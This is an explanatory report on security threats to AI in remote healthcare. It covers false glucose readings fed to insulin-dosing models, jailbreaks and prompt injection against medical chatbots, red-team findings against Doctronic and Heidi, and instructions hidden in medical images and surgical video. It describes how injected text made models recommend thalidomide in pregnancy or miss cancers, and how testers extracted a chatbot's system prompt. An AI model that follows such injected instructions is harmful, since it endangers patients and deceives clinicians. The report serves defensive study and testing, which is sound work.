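# Security threats to AI-enabled healthcare and telemedicine: manipulated prompts, false device signals and compromised supply chains

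## How AI-enabled remote care works and where it can be attacked

Telemedicine is medical care at a distance, in which patients describe symptoms, send pictures or report measurements from home and a clinic responds. In remote patient monitoring, a branch of telemedicine, connected devices collect a patient's measurements at home and send them to a care provider. AI models now answer patients' questions, interpret their pictures and turn sensor readings into alarms or doses, in some products before any clinician has seen the result. An attacker can often make such a system give wrong or harmful output by changing what the model receives, without breaking into the model itself.

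Many people already use chatbots for health information. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools or chatbots for this purpose at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024 (the margin of error is 3 percentage points). For AI-enabled medical devices, the available figure is the number of products, not how many patients use them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of these devices, which it updated on September 4, 2026, according to FDA's *CDRH New* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) puts the total at 1,614, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Many of these devices are used only in hospitals. None of them uses generative AI (models that compose new text or images), so the list doesn't include the chatbots people consult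 about their health. FDA is taking public comments until October 19, 2026 on how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI.

### Three kinds of system

A patient-facing chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. The patient types a question, the app adds standing instructions from the company that operates it, and the model writes a reply. Newer products also give the model the patient's medical history. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon One Medical all launched chatbots that can do this in January 2026. Amazon's assistant also connects patients to clinical care when they show urgent symptoms, which is a step towards an agent, an LLM that can use tools to take actions such as sending messages or placing orders. The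 patient, anyone who can write into the record and anyone who controls the operator's instructions can shape the reply. Usually no clinician checks it, and 69% of people who consult AI about health at least monthly told KFF they could distinguish true from false information in a chatbot's answers.

Other systems read images or recordings. A phone camera or wearable heart monitor captures the data, an app uploads it, and a model returns a label or score that a clinician or the patient acts on. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined five FDA-cleared AI devices, including IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and Oxehealth Vital Signs, which works from a camera feed. A clinic or hospital normally owns the camera used with products like these. When a patient photographs a mole at home, the clinic doesn't control the camera, the phone or the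 connection, and it may be unable to tell whether someone edited the file before it arrived.

In a monitoring system, sensors send readings every few minutes, and a model interprets them to produce an alarm, a recommended dose or a command to a device on the patient's body. The system runs unattended, and nobody looks at most of the inputs. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a wrong prediction is much harder to notice when patients use a device at home without continuous supervision, as they do with the One Drop glucose monitor, than when a practitioner operates it.

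### From a glucose reading to an insulin dose

Both research teams use blood-glucose management as their worked example, a good choice because the output, insulin, goes into the patient's body. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so too little leaves the level high, while too much lowers it sharply and can kill. Elnawawy and colleagues put the normal range at 80 to 125 milligrams per decilitre and hypoglycaemia, a dangerous shortage of glucose, below 70 to 80.

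The chain starts with a sensor on the patient's body, which measures glucose about every five minutes and sends each value to a phone over Bluetooth. A meter company makes the sensor, and usually a different company makes the app. Someone who exploits a flaw in the sensor's firmware (its built-in software) can change the values before they leave the device, and someone nearby with radio equipment may be able to disturb the measurement. An attacker within Bluetooth range can also intercept the values between the sensor and the phone and pass on altered ones.

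The phone and its operating system often come from different companies, and another company supplies the app. The app stores and displays the readings and adds other data the model needs, such as meal times, carbohydrates eaten and recent insulin doses. The patient types in some of this data, and a smartwatch or another device may supply the rest. Malicious software on the phone could alter any of it, as could a person holding the phone.

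From there the data travel through the home router and the internet to a cloud server, using equipment and services from router makers, network operators and a cloud company. Anyone who controls the router or the connection can change readings on the way if the app does not protect them properly. On the server, the app developer's model predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the system uses the prediction to calculate an insulin dose. An intruder on the server, a dishonest employee, or a supplier of the model's software or training data could change how the system predicts glucose or calculates the dose.

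The dose then returns to the phone. The app either displays it for the patient, who injects the insulin by hand, or sends it to an insulin pump, usually from yet another manufacturer. A patient can refuse an absurd dose, but a pump has only the limits its manufacturer built in. At this stage an attacker could again target the phone, the link to the pump, or the pump itself, which Hallajiyan and colleagues note may also be susceptible to electromagnetic interference.

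An attacker can cause a wrong dose by exploiting a single vulnerability. In an example based on the app Dreamed Advisor Pro, Elnawawy and colleagues assume that the pump and cloud server are secure, but a sound model can still compute the wrong dose from a false reading. They also carried out such an attack through a known Bluetooth flaw. They targeted a published prediction model because the app's maker does not disclose its own.

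A flaw that looks minor on its own can be more serious when an attacker combines it with another. For example, an attacker might be able to change a glucose meter's readings but only read the data on a phone. The attacker can use the phone's log of meals and recent insulin doses to choose false readings that are physiologically believable, which the model is more likely to accept as valid.

### Why no maker can secure the whole in advance

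The app's developer does not know which devices the app will run with. Dreamed Advisor Pro is compatible with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and every approved non-continuous meter. With, say, twenty phone models and three pumps, the nine monitors alone allow 540 combinations, each with its own flaws, some of which nobody will discover until years after the app has gone on sale. A patient or nurse with no security training picks the combination and connects the parts.

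Hallajiyan and colleagues contrast this with cars, industrial control systems and ordinary smart-home products, where one manufacturer typically designs both the device and its cloud software. The contrast is a little overstated because cars also contain parts from many suppliers, but a carmaker at least assembles the parts before the sale and can test the result.

Glucose levels vary so much between people, and in one person over a day, that no simple rule separates false readings from true ones. A reading of 190 mg/dL after lunch could result from an attack or from the meal. The choice of protection also depends on where the device is used. A hospital usually has a bigger security budget than a household, so a protection that suits one may be unaffordable or unworkable in the other.

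In its guidance to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), FDA acknowledges that they may not be able to account for every environment of use. It recommends that they control risks for the worst one they can expect, such as the least secure network configuration. In FDA's example, a simple thermometer with no connections needs few security controls, while a thermometer in a safety-critical control loop needs far more, even if the instrument is the same. Methods exist for analysing such a system as a whole, and they are best discussed with the classification of threats.

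### Threat, vulnerability, hazard and risk

Security and safety specialists distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities, hazards and risks. The FDA defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm a device, an organisation or a person through an information system, by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether in software, human behaviour or a procedure. Safety engineers define a hazard as a system state that might lead to an unacceptable loss. Elnawawy and colleagues define risk as the probability that someone exploits a vulnerability, together with the potential impact.

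In the glucose example, the threat is that someone near the patient alters her readings. The vulnerability is a Bluetooth link that accepts data from an impostor. The hazard is a pump that delivers insulin while her glucose is already low, and the harm is the hypoglycaemia that follows. The risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The hazard can also arise without an attacker, so safety and security analyses of the same pump overlap but are not identical.

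Three further terms describe what an attacker can violate.

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can reach the data. An outsider who reads the patient's insulin log breaches it.
- Integrity means that data and software are accurate and complete and that nobody has improperly changed them. An altered glucose reading breaches it.
- Availability means that data and systems are usable when someone needs them. If an attacker blocks the cloud server and no dose arrives, availability has failed.

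An attack that makes a medical model give a wrong answer is nearly always an attack on integrity, though a breach of confidentiality may help the attacker prepare it, as with the phone's meal log.

### The same wrong dose from an error and from an attack

A model error and an attack can cause the same dangerous overdose. Suppose a patient needs 2 units of insulin on Monday evening and again on Thursday evening, but her pump delivers 6 both times. On Monday, her glucose readings are accurate, but the model overestimates how far her glucose will rise because she has eaten a dish that was rare in its training data. On Thursday, she eats something familiar and the model would get the dose right, but an attacker on the Bluetooth link has replaced her readings with higher ones.

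Monday's wrong dose came from an ordinary model error, and Thursday's came from an attack. Better training data would have helped prevent the first but not the second, which required protecting the link. The attack is also harder to spot in the log. Monday's log shows true readings and a dose that does not fit them, but Thursday's dose fits the false high readings recorded with it, so only a comparison with the meter's own memory or a fresh blood test would expose the attack. Because an attacker can also choose the patient and the time, and try again, error rates measured in normal use do not predict how a system will perform under attack.

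Much of the public worry about medical AI concerns errors. According to TechTarget, the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the biggest health-technology hazard of 2026. ECRI was concerned about false, misleading or biased answers, which can occur without an attacker.

### Training and inference

An attacker can target a model during training or inference. A model is a function f(x; θ) that computes an output from an input x and parameters θ, which are the model's internal numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts θ to bring the outputs as close as possible to the known answers y over many example pairs (x, y). For a model that predicts glucose, each x would contain past readings, meals and doses, and y would be the glucose level that followed. During inference, θ stays fixed and the model computes an output for a new x.

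A training-time attack corrupts the training pairs, or the model's parameters θ directly, so it can affect every patient who later uses the model. An inference-time attack leaves θ unchanged and replaces the input x, which affects the person whose input was replaced.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Inference | As a user, talks a model out of its own safety rules |
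| Prompt injection | Inference | Adds instructions that displace those of the operator or user; in the indirect form, a document, image or web page carries them |
| Adversarial example | Inference | Changes an image or recording slightly so that the model misclassifies it |
| False data injection | Inference | Feeds the model readings that do not describe the patient's true state; signal injection does this by physically interfering with a sensor |
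| Data poisoning | Training | Corrupts the data from which the model learns |
| Backdoor | Training, then inference | Plants hidden behaviour in the model, then puts a chosen trigger into its input |
| Supply-chain compromise | Either | Tampers with an outside model, dataset, program, device or service that the product depends on |

Elnawawy and colleagues looked at 20 FDA-approved devices from 13 medical specialties and searched the literature for attacks on the type of algorithm each uses. Most of the algorithms were open to inference-time attacks and a few to training-time attacks. However, as the team acknowledges, a published attack on a type of algorithm does not establish that a particular product is vulnerable. For some devices, they also had to estimate the algorithm from the task. They consider inference-time attacks easier because they need fewer malicious inputs. Training-time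 attacks seem more plausible in hospitals, where one shared device collects data from many patients and an intruder who controls it for long enough can corrupt a useful share of a future training set.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

How hard an attack is depends on the attacker's position. Researchers describe this position in a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes several kinds of access. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. The least demanding kind is query access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Anyone who opens an account with a glucose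 app and enters invented readings has query access.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. A former engineer at the app's developer might come close. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can observe. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when someone knows the model's design from a publication but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible attacker.

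Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the output the attacker wanted. A 90% rate should worry a care provider much more if it was achieved by an outsider typing into a public chatbot than in a white-box experiment on a laboratory copy of a model.

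## Manipulated prompts to medical chatbots

An attacker can change a medical chatbot's advice using only text, either by typing it directly or by adding it to a message a patient is sending. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, unlike a fine-tuning attack, which retrains the model.

### Attacks and honest questions

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model's safety rules, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a prompt injection works because the model interprets the attacker's input as instructions rather than data. The injection is direct if those instructions are in the user's own message.

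Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot knows that a trick produced the answer, but the victim of a prompt injection may not. If a program on a patient's computer secretly adds an instruction to her honest question, she has no reason to doubt the reply. The two attacks overlap, because a user can also type false operator instructions to switch off the safety rules.

Patients can get dangerous answers without any attack. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* gives the example of a newly diagnosed cancer patient who asks which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer. A chatbot may accept the false assumption that such clinics exist. The article reports on a BMJ Open study in which researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each, using the free versions available in February 2025. They rated nearly 20% of the answers highly problematic. Ordinary use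 would probably produce fewer bad answers, because the researchers had worded the questions to mislead. False details can have a similar effect. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), a Mount Sinai study, tested models on fictional cases that each contained one invented medical term, such as a made-up disease or test. Without safeguards, models accepted the false information in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025).

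A patient's honest wording can bypass a medical chatbot's safeguards more often than a crude attack. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) tested a small medical model from 2025 with 250 questions that it should refuse under Google's own rules, such as requests for an exact dose. Buskila asked each question three times in each of six wordings. The model gave a prohibited answer 29.0% of the time when the question was unchanged and 53.1% when the user said it came from a medical licensing exam. Blunt orders to answer raised the rate to about 32%, which was not a statistically significant increase. The rate was 43.7% when the user said that a doctor had already approved the unsafe course, which a patient who misunderstood her doctor could write in good faith. On questions about skipping emergency care, this wording raised the rate from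 2% to 25%.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Buskila's three automatic graders all agreed on only 36.1% of answers, and because a prohibited answer could be medically sound, such as a warning against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. Whatever the true percentages, a filter that blocked every false claim about a doctor's advice would also turn away patients who had misheard the advice, since the model receives the same words from them as from a liar.

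### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A chatbot app joins the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the new message into one sequence of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. An operator's rule against recommending doses and a patient's remark that she takes warfarin both enter the calculation as tokens.

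Markers in the text show where the operator's part ends and the user's begins, and companies train models to give the operator's part more weight. This training makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but no step in the calculation checks who wrote a token and stops it from acting as an instruction. Databases had a related weakness: text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, but a standard LLM has no separate input for data. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that because prompts carry both commands and data, tampering with data can become an injection.

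A medical chatbot can't ignore everything a user asks or asserts. It has to follow a request for simpler language, and it has to change its advice when a user mentions that she is pregnant. A user who reports that a guideline changed last month may be right, since the model's training data end earlier. An attacker can imitate any of these messages. This doesn't mean every attack must succeed, and success rates differ a good deal between models, but an operator can't count on the rate being zero.

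### The JAMA Network Open study

The most detailed test of prompt injection in medical conversations is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025). The researchers wrote 12 clinical scenarios and tested them on three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each scenario three times per model with an injection and three times without, for a total of 108 injected and 108 control dialogues.

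Each dialogue had six turns. The simulated patient described a complaint, and the model assessed it. In turn 3, the patient asked for treatment, and the researchers' software added the injected instructions. The researchers judged whether the attack had succeeded by the model's main recommendation in turn 4. The patient then asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice in turn 6, which let the researchers check whether the bad recommendation had persisted.

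In seven scenarios, the researchers used a context-aware strategy, which tailored the manipulation to the patient's details so that recommending an unsuitable remedy sounded like ordinary medical reasoning. The attacker in these scenarios promoted either the herbal remedy red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. For the other five scenarios, which involved more dangerous recommendations, the researchers fabricated evidence, such as a meta-analysis or guideline excerpt attributed to a reputable source.

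The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 of their dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. The paper reports four unsafe recommendations in the control dialogues in one place and one in another, but both counts are far below 102.

The paper also appears to swap the totals for its two highest harm levels. It reports 33 successes in 36 dialogues for extremely high harm and 42 in 45 for high harm. However, it lists five extremely high-harm scenarios and four high-harm ones, with nine injected dialogues each, which would make 45 and 36 dialogues respectively.

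| Harm level | Scenarios | Injected dialogues | Successes as printed | Successes implied by the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Red ginseng for diabetes, for hypertension and for an infection in pregnancy | 27 | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| High | Red ginseng during cancer treatment and for rectal bleeding; oxycodone for severe cough, with and without fever | 36 | 42 of 45 | 33 of 36 (91.7%) |
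| Extremely high | Oxycodone for tension headache and for dental pain; meperidine with an interacting antidepressant; thalidomide in pregnancy; methotrexate and ginseng in pregnancy | 45 | 33 of 36 | 42 of 45 (93.3%) |

The six failed attacks support the corrected figures. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all three attempts, and the other three failures came from the two cough scenarios. The correction barely changes the percentages, but the attacks no longer appear to fail slightly more often as the danger grows. Claude 3 Haiku's refusals were also narrower than the paper suggests, since every attack in the other extremely high-harm pregnancy scenario succeeded.

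At turn 6, the manipulated recommendation was still present in 75 of 108 dialogues (69.4%). The models differed much more than at turn 4, with 31 of 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 30 for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for Claude 3 Haiku. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) gives over 80% for all three, which is wrong for Claude. The injection did not cause all of the bad advice. In the opioid scenarios, half of the injected dialogues still contained it at turn 6, but so did 10 of 36 controls.

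In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tested the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that inserted hidden instructions before her first message, and ran each conversation to turn 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in five of five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the 15 control runs produced the recommendation. In Claude's one safe run, the injected material appeared at first, but the model then corrected itself.

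Fourteen out of 15 is a high rate, but it comes from a single scenario. Even five successes in five independent runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, at the 95% confidence level. The test shows that these flagship models could be made to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient, but it provides little evidence of how they compare with one another or would behave in other scenarios.

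### Tests on other models

A larger set of attacks gives broadly similar results for models that anyone can download. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tested 13 of them, released between 2023 and 2025, including the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They graded each answer from 0 to 4 for harm and reported how often direct injection led to severe harm, meaning a grade of at least 3. Without defences, the rate ranged from 64.2% for Mixtral-8x7B to 98.5% for Meditron-7B. Medical training did not protect the models, as five of the six medical models had rates of 88% or more, compared with none of the seven general models. Simple defences lowered some rates, but never below 50.7%.

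These rates are probably too high. A language model did the grading, and only 72.8% of its verdicts on direct and indirect attacks were in a usable form. Lee, Jang and Choi counted the unusable ones as unsafe, a cautious choice for a safety benchmark but a poor way to estimate how often patients would receive harmful advice.

Buskila's test in July 2026 also used a model from 2025. The companies behind the three flagships have released newer models since October 2025, and none of these experiments gives a success rate for them. They may resist manipulated prompts better, but an operator would have to test them to find out.

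### Red-team reports on Doctronic and Heidi

Laboratory experiments on a model alone leave out the filters, rules and human reviewers that a company may have added. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can cover the whole product. Mindgard, a security firm with a commercial interest in finding flaws, has published reports on two medical products.

Doctronic is a health chatbot whose maker also runs a prescription-renewal pilot in Utah. In January 2026, Mindgard's testers got the public chatbot to treat a user's messages as if they came from its operator. The chatbot disclosed about sixty pages of internal instructions, according to Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*. The testers then gave it invented official notices, presented as updates to its medical knowledge. The chatbot accepted a false claim that authorities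 had suspended Covid-19 vaccines, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment, and adopted a standard OxyContin dose of 30 milligrams every 12 hours. That dose is triple the typical level for most adults, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard does not report how many attempts it made, so the success rate is unknown, and neither account names the underlying model.

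The false dose also persisted beyond the conversation. Before a video consultation, Doctronic writes a clinical summary and sends it to the physician. In Mindgard's test, the summary recommended the tripled dose as though it were the chatbot's own judgement. The product stored the summary and added it to the model's instructions in later chats, so a user could delete the original conversation and still find the false dose in a new one.

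Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Axios that the company continually tests its systems against attacks and that a licensed physician reviews any prescription before authorising it. He said that prescriptions in Utah must also pass eligibility rules and protocol checks, and that all Doctronic programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, regardless of what a conversation or note contains. Mindgard tested the public chatbot rather than the Utah tool, and neither requested nor obtained a prescription. It had reported the flaws through a support ticket. Doctronic closed the ticket two days after receiving the findings, and closed it again after Mindgard replied that the flaws remained.

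The exclusion of controlled substances is the strongest part of the reply. If ordinary software outside the model enforces it, no wording in a chat can remove it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system in Utah also may not start prescriptions or change treatment plans. That restriction should stop a tripled dose there, even of an uncontrolled drug. The reply doesn't cover advice that needs no prescription, such as false claims about vaccines. It also relies on physicians to catch an error that reaches them in a professional-looking note.

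In Utah, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months, but that figure comes from ordinary requests and doesn't establish how well such a check works under attack. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that physicians reviewed every recommendation in the first phase and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Full automation would remove the reviewer on whom part of Pavelle's answer depends.

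The second product, Heidi, writes clinical notes for staff in New Zealand's emergency departments. Green reports in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* that Mindgard used only typed prompts to get Heidi to give diagnoses, a methamphetamine recipe and advice on making bombs. The person typing would normally be a clinician, who has little to gain from the attack. The diagnoses matter more to patients than the bomb-making advice because Heidi's guidelines limit it to generating clinical notes, according to Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*.

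### Is patient-facing use premature?

Lee and colleagues conclude that "patient-facing deployment of medical LLMs remains premature". This conclusion depends on four premises, and their experiments support some better than others.

The first premise is that injected text can make the models recommend harmful treatment. The evidence is good for the three small models and weaker for the flagships, which were tested in one scenario. MPIB found consistent results with different models and attacks, so the result is unlikely to depend on one set of prompts.

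The conclusion also depends on attackers being able to get the text into patients' conversations, which the experiments assume. Lee and colleagues mention browser extensions, plug-ins and altered responses from outside services as possible routes, but did not measure how often anyone uses them against patients. Doctronic's testers needed no such route because they were deceiving a chatbot in their own sessions rather than in patients' sessions.

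The third premise is that the harmful answer reaches a patient who acts on it. Lee and colleagues tested the models with simulated patients and without clinicians. A pregnant woman who receives a recommendation for thalidomide still has to get it from a prescriber or pharmacist, who should refuse. But a patient who is told to take red ginseng for diabetes can buy it herself and may delay proper treatment. The ginseng attacks succeeded all 45 times, and the advice persisted to turn 6 in 41 of them. The scenarios that clinicians ranked as least harmful may therefore be the most likely to hurt someone.

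Finally, the risk has to outweigh what patients would lose without the chatbots. The study does not measure the chatbots' benefits, and many people who lost a medical chatbot would probably ask a general one instead. The evidence does support a narrower demand that makers test a product against attacks before its unreviewed answers can determine treatment. Lee and colleagues also want regulators to require such tests.

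### If the attacker already controls the browser

A more specific problem with the flagship test is that malicious code able to rewrite a patient's outgoing message can usually rewrite the page she sees as well. The attacker could let the model give a sound answer and replace it on the screen with a recommendation for thalidomide, so a model that resisted every injection would leave the patient no safer. The same code could alter laboratory results on a patient portal, but few people would take that as evidence that patient portals are premature.

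One reply is that injected text persists. An attacker who rewrites the screen must also alter every later answer, or the model will contradict the false advice when the patient asks about it. A single injection at the start influenced all four turns with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This alone saves the attacker only some work, because code that stays in the browser can keep rewriting the answers. Persistence matters much more when the product stores the conversation on its server. Unlike a change to the screen, an injection can then affect what the patient reads on another device, what the model receives next month and what her physician sees, as the false OxyContin dose did in Doctronic's notes.

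A defender of the study can also argue that injection makes bad advice more plausible, because a manipulated model fits the advice to the patient's history and answers her objections, which a fixed piece of false text cannot do. Such steering can mislead even experts. In a preprint, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians an AI assistant for anonymised neurocritical care cases. When the researchers had secretly instructed it to steer towards harmful options, the physicians made harmful choices at 49% of the targeted decision points, compared with 2% when it steered towards correct ones. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. But the attacker in the browser could produce equally plausible advice by sending the conversation to a model of her own and displaying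 its replies, so injection makes this easier but isn't necessary.

Whether injection helps an attacker evade checks on the chatbot's output depends on the check. A filter on the operator's server examines the answer before sending it, so a harmful recommendation produced by injection has to get past the filter, but text inserted later in the browser does not. Injection has an advantage over browser tampering only against a check that the displayed answer matches the one the server sent, which the harmful answer passes because it came from the model.

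Persistence on the server is therefore the best reply, but the flagship test did not examine it, since each run ended at turn 4 of a single conversation. The test is more informative about attackers who can add text to a conversation but cannot change the screen, because their success depends on whether the model follows that text. For example, a relative could prepare a chat before handing over the phone, or a compromised plug-in could add text to the patient's message.

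## Instructions hidden in images, records and retrieved documents

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts hostile instructions in material that a model reads on an honest user's behalf, such as a scan, a letter or a web page. The patient's message reaches the model as she wrote it, whereas in the thalidomide test simulated browser code altered it. She and her clinician may never see the text that changed the answer.

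*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the weakness to a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page may decide what it says, and a tool's provider may decide what data it returns, but neither may redefine the user's task. A doctor who finds a line in a referral letter telling her to email the patient's file to a stranger ignores it or calls to check. A model can't reliably separate instructions from data, so it may treat that line as part of the task.

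Some ordinary clinical requests blur the line between a document's content and instructions to the model. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) gives examples of what clinicians typed into a model connected to patient records, including a request to fill in an uploaded questionnaire from the record. The model can only do this by acting on the questions in the form, which the clinician probably didn't write. An attacker could exploit the same behaviour by adding a hostile instruction to the form.

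### Routes in remote care

A patient may upload a photograph of a rash, or a scan from an outside imaging centre. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, can read any writing in the picture. Writing that is tiny or nearly the same colour as the background may be legible to the model but easy for a busy person to miss. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that hospitals receive many images from outside, sometimes on unprotected discs, and will probably send them to another company's model. An attacker can therefore add the text before the file reaches the hospital's network.

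An attacker could also hide instructions in a referral letter. If software extracts all the text in a document for the model, the model may receive words that a person looking at the page wouldn't notice. More people can write in the free-text fields of a health record, including patients using a portal, staff, and other hospitals whose notes the clinic imports. Text also stays in the record, so the model may read the same malicious instruction again a year later.

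The remaining routes for hidden instructions start outside the clinic. A chatbot that searches the web or a medical library reads articles by people the clinic has never dealt with. It may also call a tool, such as a drug-interaction checker, and read its output. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) warns that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data sources, gives attackers new ways to use malicious tools and indirect injection.

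### Hidden text in cancer images

In 2024, Clusmann and colleagues tested whether writing in a medical image could make a model overlook a cancer. They gave four models images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue microscopy. They asked the models to describe each image and supplied a template for the answer. The injected instruction directed the model to name the organ and report that it looked healthy.

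The researchers typed the instruction into the prompt, or placed it in the image or in another image that the model received just before. They also varied its visibility, using large high-contrast letters, low-contrast letters and tiny ones. A physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion.

| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
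| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The increase was statistically significant for every model. Because the models often missed cancers even without an attack, Clusmann and colleagues defined the attack success rate as the difference between the two miss rates, which was 67 percentage points for GPT-4o. The right-hand column combines all three injection methods, one of which, typing the instruction into the prompt, is a direct injection. But text in the image was about as harmful as typed text for most of the models, so the direct attacks don't explain the result. Text in the preceding image was less harmful. The paper reports 594 attacks in all, but its sample sizes for the right-hand column add up to 509.

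Hiding the injected text worked against only some models. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many lesions when the text was faint or tiny as when it was plain. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed fewer lesions with low-contrast text than with plain text, with miss rates falling from 69% to 14% and from 58% to 33%, respectively. The 14% is lower than Claude 3 Opus's miss rate with no injection at all, so the model probably didn't read the faint text. This difference also shows how much these percentages can vary with only 18 patients.

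The team tried adding a reminder to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and combining the two. None of these helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical reminder cut successful injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

### What the surgical study changes

All the patients in Clusmann's experiment had cancer, so it could measure missed disease but not false alarms. It also used still images and 2024 models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) extended the work to video and some newer models. They used 100 clips, mostly 30 seconds long, from keyhole surgery and colonoscopy. The eight tasks included finding bleeding, polyps, and needles or sponges left in the patient.

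The researchers ran each clip three times without an attack and three times under each of five attacks. One attack added a false sentence to the typed prompt. The other four placed a false caption in the corner of the video for the first frame, the last frame, the first half or the whole clip. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all tasks.

| Model | No attack | Typed sentence | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
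|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 61 | 57 | 29 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 71 | 73 | 54 | 50 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 44 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 39 | 59 | 26 | 16 |

A caption in just one of the roughly 750 frames in a typical clip reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Longer captions reduced every model's accuracy further. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected than its predecessor and occasionally warned that the caption didn't match the video, but it still got half the answers wrong when the caption stayed on screen throughout.

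The attacks could cause false alarms as well as missed findings. On ten clips with no bleeding, a caption reporting bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. On ten clips with visible bleeding, a caption reporting no bleeding cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. False alarms could lead to unnecessary interventions or cause staff to ignore the system.

Zhang and colleagues also disguised the false caption as a readout from surgical equipment. GPT-o4-mini-high got 50% right with both the disguised and the obvious caption, but the disguise weakened the attack on the other three models. A surgical team could easily mistake such a readout for part of the normal display. The researchers reasonably conclude that people watching the screen are not a sufficient safeguard, although they didn't test whether surgical teams would notice the false readout.

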